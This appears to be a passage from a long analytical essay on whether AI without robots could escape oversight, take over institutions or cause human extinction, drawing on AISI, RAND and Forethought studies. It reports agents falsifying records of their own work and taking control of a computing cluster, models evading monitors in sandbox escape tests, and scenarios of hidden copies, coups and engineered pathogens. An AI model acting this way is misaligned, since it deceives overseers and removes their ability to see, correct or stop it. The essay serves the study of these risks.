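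The agents also extensively researched how to change the records of their own work. The investigators found false entries, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. People reconstruct incidents from those records, so false entries directly threaten information, the first thing that correction depends on. They also affect how far anyone can trust the investigation itself. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not see a small part of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own response was outside their remit.

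This was a loss of oversight on a fairly large scale, and it involved no robots. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI also lost the ability to stop the agents. Activity fell after a large number of runs ended early on 12 July, but the investigators don't know why so many ended together, so the drop doesn't prove that someone deliberately stopped the agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied more systematically whether people can tell what an AI is doing. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which AISI published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts and divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence &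 Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

People often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to a Chinese news summary of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without writing any reasoning, including problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The best earlier models managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

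In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

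People asked for the bad behaviour in these tests, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They do suggest that information is becoming the weakest of the three supports. A developer with full authority over an agent and a working stop button may never find a reason to press it if they can't see what the agent is doing.

### Why not switch off the hardware?

An AI runs on chips that need electricity, and people control the electricity. However clever the AI is, without a robot it can't stop a technician from pulling out a cable. This is the best objection to the idea that people could lose control of an AI that has no body. It seems decisive to me for an ordinary chatbot in its developer's own data centre.

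The objection has four premises: people own the hardware, they know which hardware to switch off, they will accept the consequences of switching it off, and nobody keeps the system running. Every data centre belongs to some person, company or state, and people can walk into it, so the first premise looks the safest. But the owners of the hardware are often not the people responsible for the AI. A developer can't shut down a server that its runaway agent has rented from a firm abroad, for example. In Karnofsky's imagined AI headquarters, the AI's human allies would legally own the building.

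People can also own a machine without controlling it. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), OpenAI's agents ended up in control of the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. OpenAI still owned the cluster, and presumably someone could have unplugged it. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form: humanity owns all the hardware, but the people who want to switch off a particular AI may need other people's permission or help. Christiano argues in the lectures that shutting an AI down is harder than it sounds.

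### Finding the right machines: the Robot Insurgency exercises

The second premise, that people know what to switch off, fails more easily. An AI with copies on many computers doesn't need to defend any of them if nobody can find them all. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that governments share information about who has large amounts of computing power.

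*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise in managing such a crisis. RAND ran it four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, for two hours each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the members of the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

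In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

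The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so blaming the wrong one in the first days could have ruled out the right response. An AI might benefit from this confusion without having planned it.

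In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug and used the government's standard list of critical sectors instead. Many of the machines would belong to private companies or come from foreign manufacturers, so the government would need their cooperation. Some players wanted manufacturers to build physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case the agents had already taken over the software. In two runs, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

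An exercise like this gives some evidence about preparation, but it can't show that AI agents could spread so widely, because its designers told the players that they had. People with long experience of government wanted to shut the agents down but did not know where to do it. The scenario involves many robots, but finding the agents and coordinating a response would have been just as hard if the agents had occupied only servers.

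### The cost of a wide shutdown

If people can't find the right machines, they can try to switch off far more than they need to. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might do this alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that has already spread around the globe and threatens a catastrophe.

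The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and nobody could know the effect without trying it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. People would also lose the power and communications they needed to fight back, while an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover.

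Shutting down the internet would be less violent but perhaps no more effective. The internet has no central switch, and it has so many redundant routes that any attempt to cut them all would probably fail. Disrupting it might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but the copies would still exist, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would search for copies of the AI and delete them. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But restrictions that keep the hunter under control might make it lose, and without them it might be hard to control afterwards. Vermeer finds this option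 more promising than the other two but highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that the existing tools may not work and that governments should plan together and concentrate on prevention. But the study does not refute the switch-off argument, because it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better wherever people can identify the target. The extreme options become tempting only when people don't know where the AI is.

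The players in the RAND exercises were mostly willing to accept disruption. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action, though they asked for better estimates of the harm to society. Such decisions are easier in an exercise, where no real economy is at stake. A real government would have to cut off hospitals, payments and power on incomplete evidence, and it might wait. The more a country's economy depends on the AI, the longer its government is likely to wait, and the AI needs no robots to benefit from the delay.

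### People who keep the system running

The last premise is that nobody will keep the AI running against the wishes of those who want it off. According to Bengio and colleagues, some people might want to weaken human control because they mean harm or believe that humans should have less control over AI. Others have become emotionally attached to AI systems and may want to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody knows how common these motives are, or whether people who have them could direct a future AI effectively.

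People can help keep an AI running without being on its side or even knowing that it exists. A hosting company that receives its monthly payment will keep a server cool and replace a broken disk without asking what the server is for. A government might refuse to switch off an AI that its rivals consider dangerous, because it thinks the AI is useful or suspects its rivals of a trick.

Switching off a computer doesn't delete the AI running on it. A model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can start it again. Somani and colleagues point out that people can run and modify openly available models with little oversight. To be sure of stopping such a model, the authorities would have to find every copy or stop everyone who might run one.

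One person could hide a copy of an AI on a disk in a drawer, but the copy would do nothing until somebody ran it. A few helpers could keep a few servers running. If the AI needed whole data centres, it would need a lot of electricity, a supply of new chips and many more people, and it would be much harder to hide. An AI may therefore have to choose between being hard to find and having enough computing power to do much.

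### Temporary and permanent loss

Temporary loss of oversight requires almost nothing physically new. Computers that people have already built and powered have to keep running until someone notices the problem and stops it, which could take minutes or weeks. The incident at OpenAI shows that people can temporarily lose at least the ability to see what agents are doing.

Permanent loss requires more, because power, cooling and repairs have to continue for as long as the AI is out of control, and eventually someone has to replace the chips. The AI doesn't have to do this work or know how to do it, as long as enough people do it for money, out of conviction or because they don't know what they are maintaining. In the passive form of loss, people would keep the machines running because they wanted the AI's services.

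The AI would need physical capabilities of its own only if people found its hardware, agreed to switch it off and met no human defenders. It would then have to use machines to guard its power supply and make repairs. Vermeer assumes something like this for his most dangerous case, an AI that can survive and function without human maintainers. None of the five definitions requires nearly this much. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording, recovery need only be extremely costly, and software and people's dependence on the AI could make it so. Recovery would be impossible regardless of what people were willing to do only if the AI's hardware could outlast a united attempt to turn it off.

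## Taking over institutions

An AI could become impossible to switch off without ruling anyone. It could run on rented servers for years, trading shares and ignoring its developer, while parliaments kept passing laws without it. To take over, it would need people to obey it, since no dictator has ever been strong enough to hold down a country alone. As long as people obeyed it, the AI would not need robot soldiers.

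### What would count as takeover

Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that takeover is hard to forecast directly, partly because it is unclear what counts as takeover. People could reasonably disagree about whether an AI had taken over if it secretly advised a head of government, owned much of an economy or could black out a country.

Suppose a prime minister secretly asks an AI about every decision and nearly always follows its advice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Human advisers have long had this kind of influence, and it falls short of takeover if the prime minister can reject the advice and have her decision carried out. But an AI that chose everything she read might never give her a reason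 to reject it. Suppose she then saw a full record of what the AI had done and why. If she could dismiss it that afternoon, it had influenced her but had not taken over. It would be much closer to takeover if she wanted to dismiss it but had to keep it because no minister could draft a budget or find out what the army was doing without it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of catastrophic AI risks, applies a similar test to whole societies. It treats surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Handing over decisions is not enough, because people delegate all the time and still keep the power to change the rules.

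An AI that controlled a third of a country's shares would be very rich, but its ownership would depend on courts, registries and banks. As long as people ran these, a government could tax the AI's income or confiscate its holdings. The AI would be closer to takeover if it could choose the judges, or if ministers were afraid to act against it because their jobs depended on its money.

An AI that could disable a power grid could threaten a blackout to stop people from raiding its servers. Karnofsky, in an essay on his blog, Cold Takes, imagines AIs with enough destructive power that people hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Such a threat would make it harder for people to regain oversight, but small countries don't usually govern their larger neighbours. Takeover would require much more, because the AI would have to run the state, and being able to destroy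 something does not necessarily mean being able to direct it. The AI could hardly black out the country every time a ministry disobeyed, and its servers probably use the same grid.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky considers a more violent outcome than takeover has to be. He asks whether AIs could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he leaves out subtle manipulation. He assumes that, for some reason, people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and he asks only whether those AIs could win.

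The argument concerns AIs that can do whatever a skilled person could do while working remotely from a computer. They are no cleverer than people, but are dangerous because there are so many of them. Creating an AI system, known as training, takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Cotra and assumes that a system of this kind arrives around 2036. A footnote in the Cold Takes essay puts training at about 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work, so the computers that trained the AI could run some 300 million copies for a year each.

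That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is rough. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the central figure in Cotra's report. With the central figure and the same training cost, there would be 30 million copies. He notes that using the report's central figures throughout would give more copies, but at a later date. One reader asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run anything. Someone replied in the comments that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked.

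The copies could then do the work of well-paid scientists, programmers and traders, and spend their earnings on more computers. They could also research how to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks this could produce billions of AIs and a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

People could still attack the data centres, so the AIs would need safe hardware. One option is Karnofsky's "AI headquarters", which human allies would rent or buy for them. The AIs might also stay on their owner's servers and fake the signs of profitable work while doing something else. They might threaten political leaders or company bosses, make a deal with a government, or defend territory with military drones that people had already put under their control. Karnofsky thinks restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger, because a single AI that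 escaped would find plenty of other machines to hack or rent, with few rival AIs competing for them.

Finally, the AIs use what they have gathered to build military equipment, make biological weapons or break into so many computer systems that other people's weapons stop working. Unsuspecting factory workers might build robots with hidden controls. Humans could shut down any AI they saw taking part, but they would also lose its work, and the headquarters could soon have more resources than the humans.

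Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate and says little about why they would. A commenter argued that even a small difference in goals might set powerful AIs against each other, and that nearly all humans would have a reason to unite against a takeover. The commenter conceded that humanity has an imperfect record of solving global problems together. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents from one developer can coordinate fairly easily, though agents from rival companies might not.

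Three hundred million AIs working remotely could not physically guard a building. In Karnofsky's argument, the AIs can gain numbers, money, allies and a headquarters through influence and hacking. They need force at the final stage because he asks whether they could defeat everyone who resists. An AI that got most people to obey might never reach that stage.

### Coups without soldiers

Human plotters also have to get people to obey them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. That would be a coup rather than an AI takeover, but the analysis shows what a takeover has to achieve physically.

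In the past, anyone who seized power needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers had to fight or at least stand aside, officials had to keep the ministries open, and workers had to keep the economy going. Troops ordered to fire on parliament may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that far outperforms humans at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build up power until they could seize control.

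These methods require very different machines. A program can replace an official who approves payments, but replacing a soldier who guards a gate requires a machine that can physically stop people from entering. The table separates the tasks of government by whether they require physical action.

| What a ruler needs | How an AI could get it through people | What could replace those people |
|---|---|---|
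| Laws, budgets and orders | Leaders sign what it drafts | Office software |
| Tax collection and payments | Officials follow its instructions | Office software |
| Warning of plots | Informers and intelligence officers report to it | Software, with existing phones and cameras |
| Arrests and guards | Police obey it | Machines that can use force |
| Victory over rebel troops | Other troops obey it | Armed drones and robots |
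| Power, food and repairs | Workers accept its pay | Robots for a very wide range of jobs |

Machines that use force would be needed only for arrests and fighting, and only if the police and soldiers refused to take part. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government can't treat them or their families too badly, because they could overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. A plotter might not need to automate a whole army, since a small loyal force in the capital could be enough if the other units stayed in their barracks.

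A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily have people check it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. The plotter would already have dismissed the soldiers and officials who might have refused to obey an AI, so the AI wouldn't need to win them over.

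### Whether people would refuse

A serious objection to the claim that influence is enough for takeover is that the people who carry the weapons and repair the power lines can stop work until machines can replace them. A persuasive AI might win over a president, but it would also need guards, drivers and electricians every day, and any of them could change their mind.

Cotra and Lee discuss a society of this kind in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra asked about an AI population sustained by a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI directed them. Lee thought it would take far more people, but agreed that an AI could run a whole society and make all the high-level decisions if people were willing to do the physical work.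 He thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably. He said he didn't think people would put up with it, then that he hoped they wouldn't.

Lee is right that people can take their earpieces out, but refusal works only if enough people do it together. Suppose 1,000 technicians keep an AI's data centres running, and it can find 50 replacements a week. If 20 of them walk out, the AI replaces them and the other 980 see what happened. If 600 walk out on the same morning, the machines start to fail before the AI can replace the technicians. Many technicians might gladly join 599 others, but very few would want to go first. They would have to find out who else was willing, and the AI might be reading their messages.

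Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about states, which might use AI to predict unrest and suppress it before it could put pressure on anyone. Even with surveillance, the AI would need police who were willing to punish the technicians, and someone else to punish police who refused. Human dictatorships face the same problem. They stay in power while each officer believes that the others will obey, and can fall within days once officers stop believing this. A fairly small number of armed robots could make a big difference, because they would not have to control the whole population if they could reliably control the police.

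An AI could also pay for obedience. Kulveit and colleagues compare future governments to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from their citizens. Such states can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out the money. If AIs earned as much as Karnofsky imagines, they could do the same. Many guards and engineers would accept a good salary from an employer they disliked, especially if somebody else would otherwise take the job. But the AI would need to keep a human economy going so that its workers had something to buy.

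In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that we should expect resistance, and criticises accounts of AI risk in which society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects anger about lost jobs and autonomy to feed into larger movements, which could be well organised because many of those affected would be skilled professionals.

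These cases only partly support the refusal argument. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against them, and the soldiers did not refuse. The writers were in a stronger position because the studios still needed scripts. Jedlička also imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers and firms that make their living from AI and would defend it against an "AI-resistance movement". If society split this way, an AI could rely on people who thought life without it would be worse, or who feared what the other side would do to them, without having to persuade those who hated it.

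People also have to know that an AI is in control before they can refuse to obey it. A soldier who might disobey an AI publicly announced as the army's commander would probably obey an ordinary order signed by the usual colonel, even if an AI had drafted it and the colonel had not read it properly. Jedlička's protesters need an opponent they can see, and they might not have one if an AI ruled through its advice to ministers.

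Some takeover scenarios also become more plausible if an AI depends on fewer people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, but suggests that millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human helpers. A few coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. Lee doubts that the number will fall so far, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

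The AI would find it hard to keep a large workforce obedient in secret, and would have to feed and house it, which in practice would mean governing much of the world economy. A small workforce would be easier to choose, pay and watch, but each helper would be harder to replace. The earpieces are meant to make replacement easier, since the AI supplies the knowledge and can put almost anyone in the job. The 2025 biology trial suggests that this may not work for difficult manual jobs, although the novices in the trial got instructions only when they asked, and a worker with an earpiece would get them all the time.

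In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. That seems right if the AI divides people, hides its role or rules well enough that most prefer not to resist. Its control would be much less secure against a population that knew what was happening and was prepared to go without electricity for a while. Influence may therefore be enough to take power, and human dictators have kept power for decades with little else. To be safe from a general strike, an AI would need machines to do the strikers' jobs, or at least to guard the people who stayed at work.

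### Power lost without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of gradual disempowerment, in which companies and governments adopt AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. People lose influence and eventually can't get it back, even if no AI tries to take power.

Institutions serve people partly for explicit reasons, such as voting, boycotts and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that economies and states implicitly depend on people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Workers earn money, spend it on things they want and pay taxes, so firms and governments have to take some notice of them. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

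If AI replaces those workers, they lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that taxes AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. It could support them with payments, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. AI would also produce more of the culture that shapes what people want, so they might not agree that they had a problem.

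Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say, like the citizens of a well-run country whose elections no longer change anything. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them. Neither requires a machine to attack anyone, though people who resisted might face an automated police force.

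The gradual transfer of institutional power to AI is a hard case for the definition of takeover because there may be no one who has taken over. Thousands of AI systems could each follow the instructions of a different company, with no common plan. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (March 2026) describes a society that keeps its voting rights and formal authority while real power moves to automated processes. Its institutions treat human judgement as a delay and bypass it, so people lose the practice and standing they would need to challenge the AI's decisions. A minister could still sign an order to reverse the process, but there might be nobody left who knew how to carry it out.

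Tom Davidson, one of the three researchers who examined coups, doubts that everybody would lose power in this way. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025, he agrees that wages could vanish but points out that people would still own the companies, data centres and land. Their AIs could invest the income for them. If AIs earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to humans. Davidson expects wealth and power to end up with a few owners and officials unless the AI is misaligned. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

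Davidson also asks how the process could disempower the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of the main AI companies, since these few dozen people could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and would have every reason to stop it. In a LessWrong discussion, *Gradual disempowerment*, another critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods.

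In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who wrote the paper with Kulveit, compared future owners to the English aristocracy. Aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings likewise kept their thrones after losing nearly all their power. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight but be unable to deliver it because of competition with other countries. He also thinks the early stages may be very comfortable, with cheap goods and excellent services. Shortages would come later, when the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy was scarce again. By then people would already have lost their influence, so starving voters would be campaigning too late.

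Duvenaud's comparisons show that owners can lose power without a revolution, but in those cases the wealth and power passed to other humans, who were building businesses and parliaments. He admits that he has no conclusive story for how people would lose even a small share of the income. In an exchange titled *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors defended the claim that loyal AI advisers might not be enough. Rival states in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because the diplomats might try to outdo each other with irreversible threats. The author was not certain of this either, and thought it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

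Davidson's notes also include his best defence of the theory, which he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their products. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend some resources on their own projects, and they prefer AIs that don't warn them about the consequences. Careful owners keep their money invested but become a shrinking minority. This version requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time without ever deliberately seeking power. Davidson suspects this would not last, because people would have millions of very capable AIs working on the problem.

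He also disputes that handing over decisions must be bad. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might achieve more of what people want than they could themselves. Under the definition used here, it would not be a takeover if people willingly gave an AI authority and could take it back. If they could not take it back, their initial approval would do little to protect them if they later changed their minds.

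### If physical labour stays human

Most of this argument assumes that AI replaces human labour in general, but AI is better at office work than at mending pipes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses an economic model to show how people might keep some physical jobs indefinitely. Suppose the world's computing power levels off, and economic growth depends on a physical task such as maintaining power lines. If replacing everyone who does the task would take more computing power than exists, machines never fully replace them. For example, if a robot needs 10 units of computing power to do one person's job, replacing a million workers takes 10 million units. A world with only 5 million units could replace at most half of them.

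The conclusion holds only while computing power has an upper limit and robots need that much of it. Better chips or more efficient robots could remove the bottleneck. The proof also shows only that some human labour remains, and there could be little of it, for low pay.

If people still did most physical labour, the economic part of gradual disempowerment would be much weaker. Electricians, farm workers and nurses would still earn wages and pay taxes. They could strike, and soldiers could still refuse to fire on them. Absolute disempowerment would be especially hard to explain, because the economy would soon stop running if its repair workers starved. The AIs or their owners would therefore have a practical reason to keep these people alive and reasonably healthy.

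That reason would not give workers much say in how the country was run. Peasants did most of the physical work for thousands of years and usually had almost no control over their rulers. Duvenaud says that life can get only so bad for people who are needed, but that concerns how rulers treat them rather than how much political power they have. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the spread of schooling and political rights partly to states' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. An AI that could do the thinking and direct manual workers would still need their labor, but it would not need them to be educated.

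Relative disempowerment could therefore progress far without robots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes one way it could begin. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If the assistants distort their human partners' judgement but the teams still outperform people working alone, more and more important work will reflect values that people would not have chosen by themselves, even while the teams' human members keep their jobs and salaries.

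## Killing every human

An AI that had taken over would still rule billions of people, and much of its power would depend on their obedience. Extinction would require killing every one of them, so its physical requirements would be very different.

### The arithmetic of survivors

RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of a population of 8.3 billion would leave about 830,000 survivors, as the table shows.

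| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.999999% | 83 |

Going from 99% to 99.99% means killing another 82 million people. The next step in the table adds only about 822,000 deaths, but the attack has already missed these people. Some may be immune, some may live far from anyone else, and others may have heard the news and shut themselves in. Killing them might take more effort than killing the first 99.99% of humanity.

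A disease that kills 99.99% of those it infects will kill 99.99% of humanity only if everyone catches it. If one person in a hundred never caught it, those 83 million survivors would outnumber the people who caught it and recovered by about a hundred to one. The number of survivors therefore depends much more on whether the disease reaches isolated communities than on small differences in its lethality.

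Survivors might still die out later. If 830,000 people survived at random, a town of 20,000 would have about two of them, and they would have to find food and then other people. Vermeer and two colleagues warn in a RAND report on extinction that a small population in a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). But 5,000 people who stayed together and grew by 1% a year would become eight billion in about 1,400 years, although few populations grew that fast for long before modern medicine. An AI could perhaps leave scattered survivors to die out, but whether they did would depend partly on luck.

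### RAND's three cases

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They began with the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Then they looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and disregarded any catastrophe with survivors.

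Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious arguments. RAND's approach partly meets that standard, since one good scenario would refute the hypothesis. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because a scenario could be likely enough to worry about without being conclusive. And if three researchers can't find a conclusive scenario, that is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

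Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered three ways in which AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in its decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it could gain control of the systems without permission. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), they concluded that strict safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this might change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions.

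RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even without those safeguards. Vermeer supposes that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, and still expects survivors. Each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000 people on average, and many people are scattered across farmland. Even if the warheads hit the places with the most to burn, the explosions would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the land where people could grow food. The comparison with the dinosaurs proves little by itself, because a smaller disaster might be enough to wipe out a species that depends on annual harvests. But small mammals survived the impact, and they could not store grain for years or grow food indoors. A more intelligent AI would face much the same limits unless it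 also built many more warheads.

RAND took pathogens more seriously. Vermeer writes that someone could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The AI would have to reach them while the staff of power stations and data centres were dying. The team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

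Public arguments about engineered plagues are mostly about how an AI would get a virus made and released, not how the disease would then reach everyone. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building a virus and releasing it. Soares suggested that an AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor, compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole model collapse. Larsen may be right that people are easy to trick, and Xing that viruses are hard to make, but neither point explains how the disease would get to a village that had blocked its only road.

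RAND's remaining case is deliberately heating the planet. Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the amount of plastic made in a year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the team's hypothesis.

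According to the same passage, it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect. So the case that comes closest to refuting the hypothesis may not require AI. Anyone who tried it would have to run a very large chemical industry and hide it from international monitoring, probably for years, and people who noticed the warming would still have time to look for the source.

### What an AI would need

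Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon drew four requirements from these cases. Vermeer's article states that an AI without all four would fail.

| What the AI would need | Is it physical? | Could people supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No | Yes, someone could order it |
| Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants | Yes | Yes, while enough of them are alive |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice | No, but those people may then do physical work | Partly, since human accomplices can lie too |
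| The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers | Yes | No |

RAND accepts that people could do the physical work in the pathogen case. The Sociable quotes its report as requiring either human assistance or generally capable robots. In the version CityNews describes, humans oversee and carry out the attack.

Human help is limited here in a way it isn't in a takeover, because the helpers have to die too. A dictator's soldiers can go on serving for decades after a coup. An AI could hide its aim from most of its helpers and might find a few who shared it. But as more people died, fewer would be left to drive lorries or repair cables, and a machine, or something the AI had already set in motion, would have to kill the last of them.

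This explains why RAND requires an AI that can run without people, which is a demanding condition, but it isn't clear that every route to extinction needs it. The minimum capabilities RAND listed for the heating case are orchestrating large-scale chemical production, hiding the intent, the actions and their effects, and having extinction as the objective. They don't include surviving without maintainers, and the gases would go on heating the planet long after the last data centre had failed. An AI indifferent to its own survival could in principle do all its work while people were still running the factories, so Vermeer's claim that it would fail without all four seems too strong for this case. The physical requirement would still be enormous, but human workers could meet it before most of the deaths occurred.

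The team also conceded that a capable attacker might combine several methods. A disease would not need to be as lethal if another attack then struck the places where survivors had gathered. That would make extinction easier, but the attacker would still have to kill the people who had stayed away from those places.

### Weapons that are not on the list

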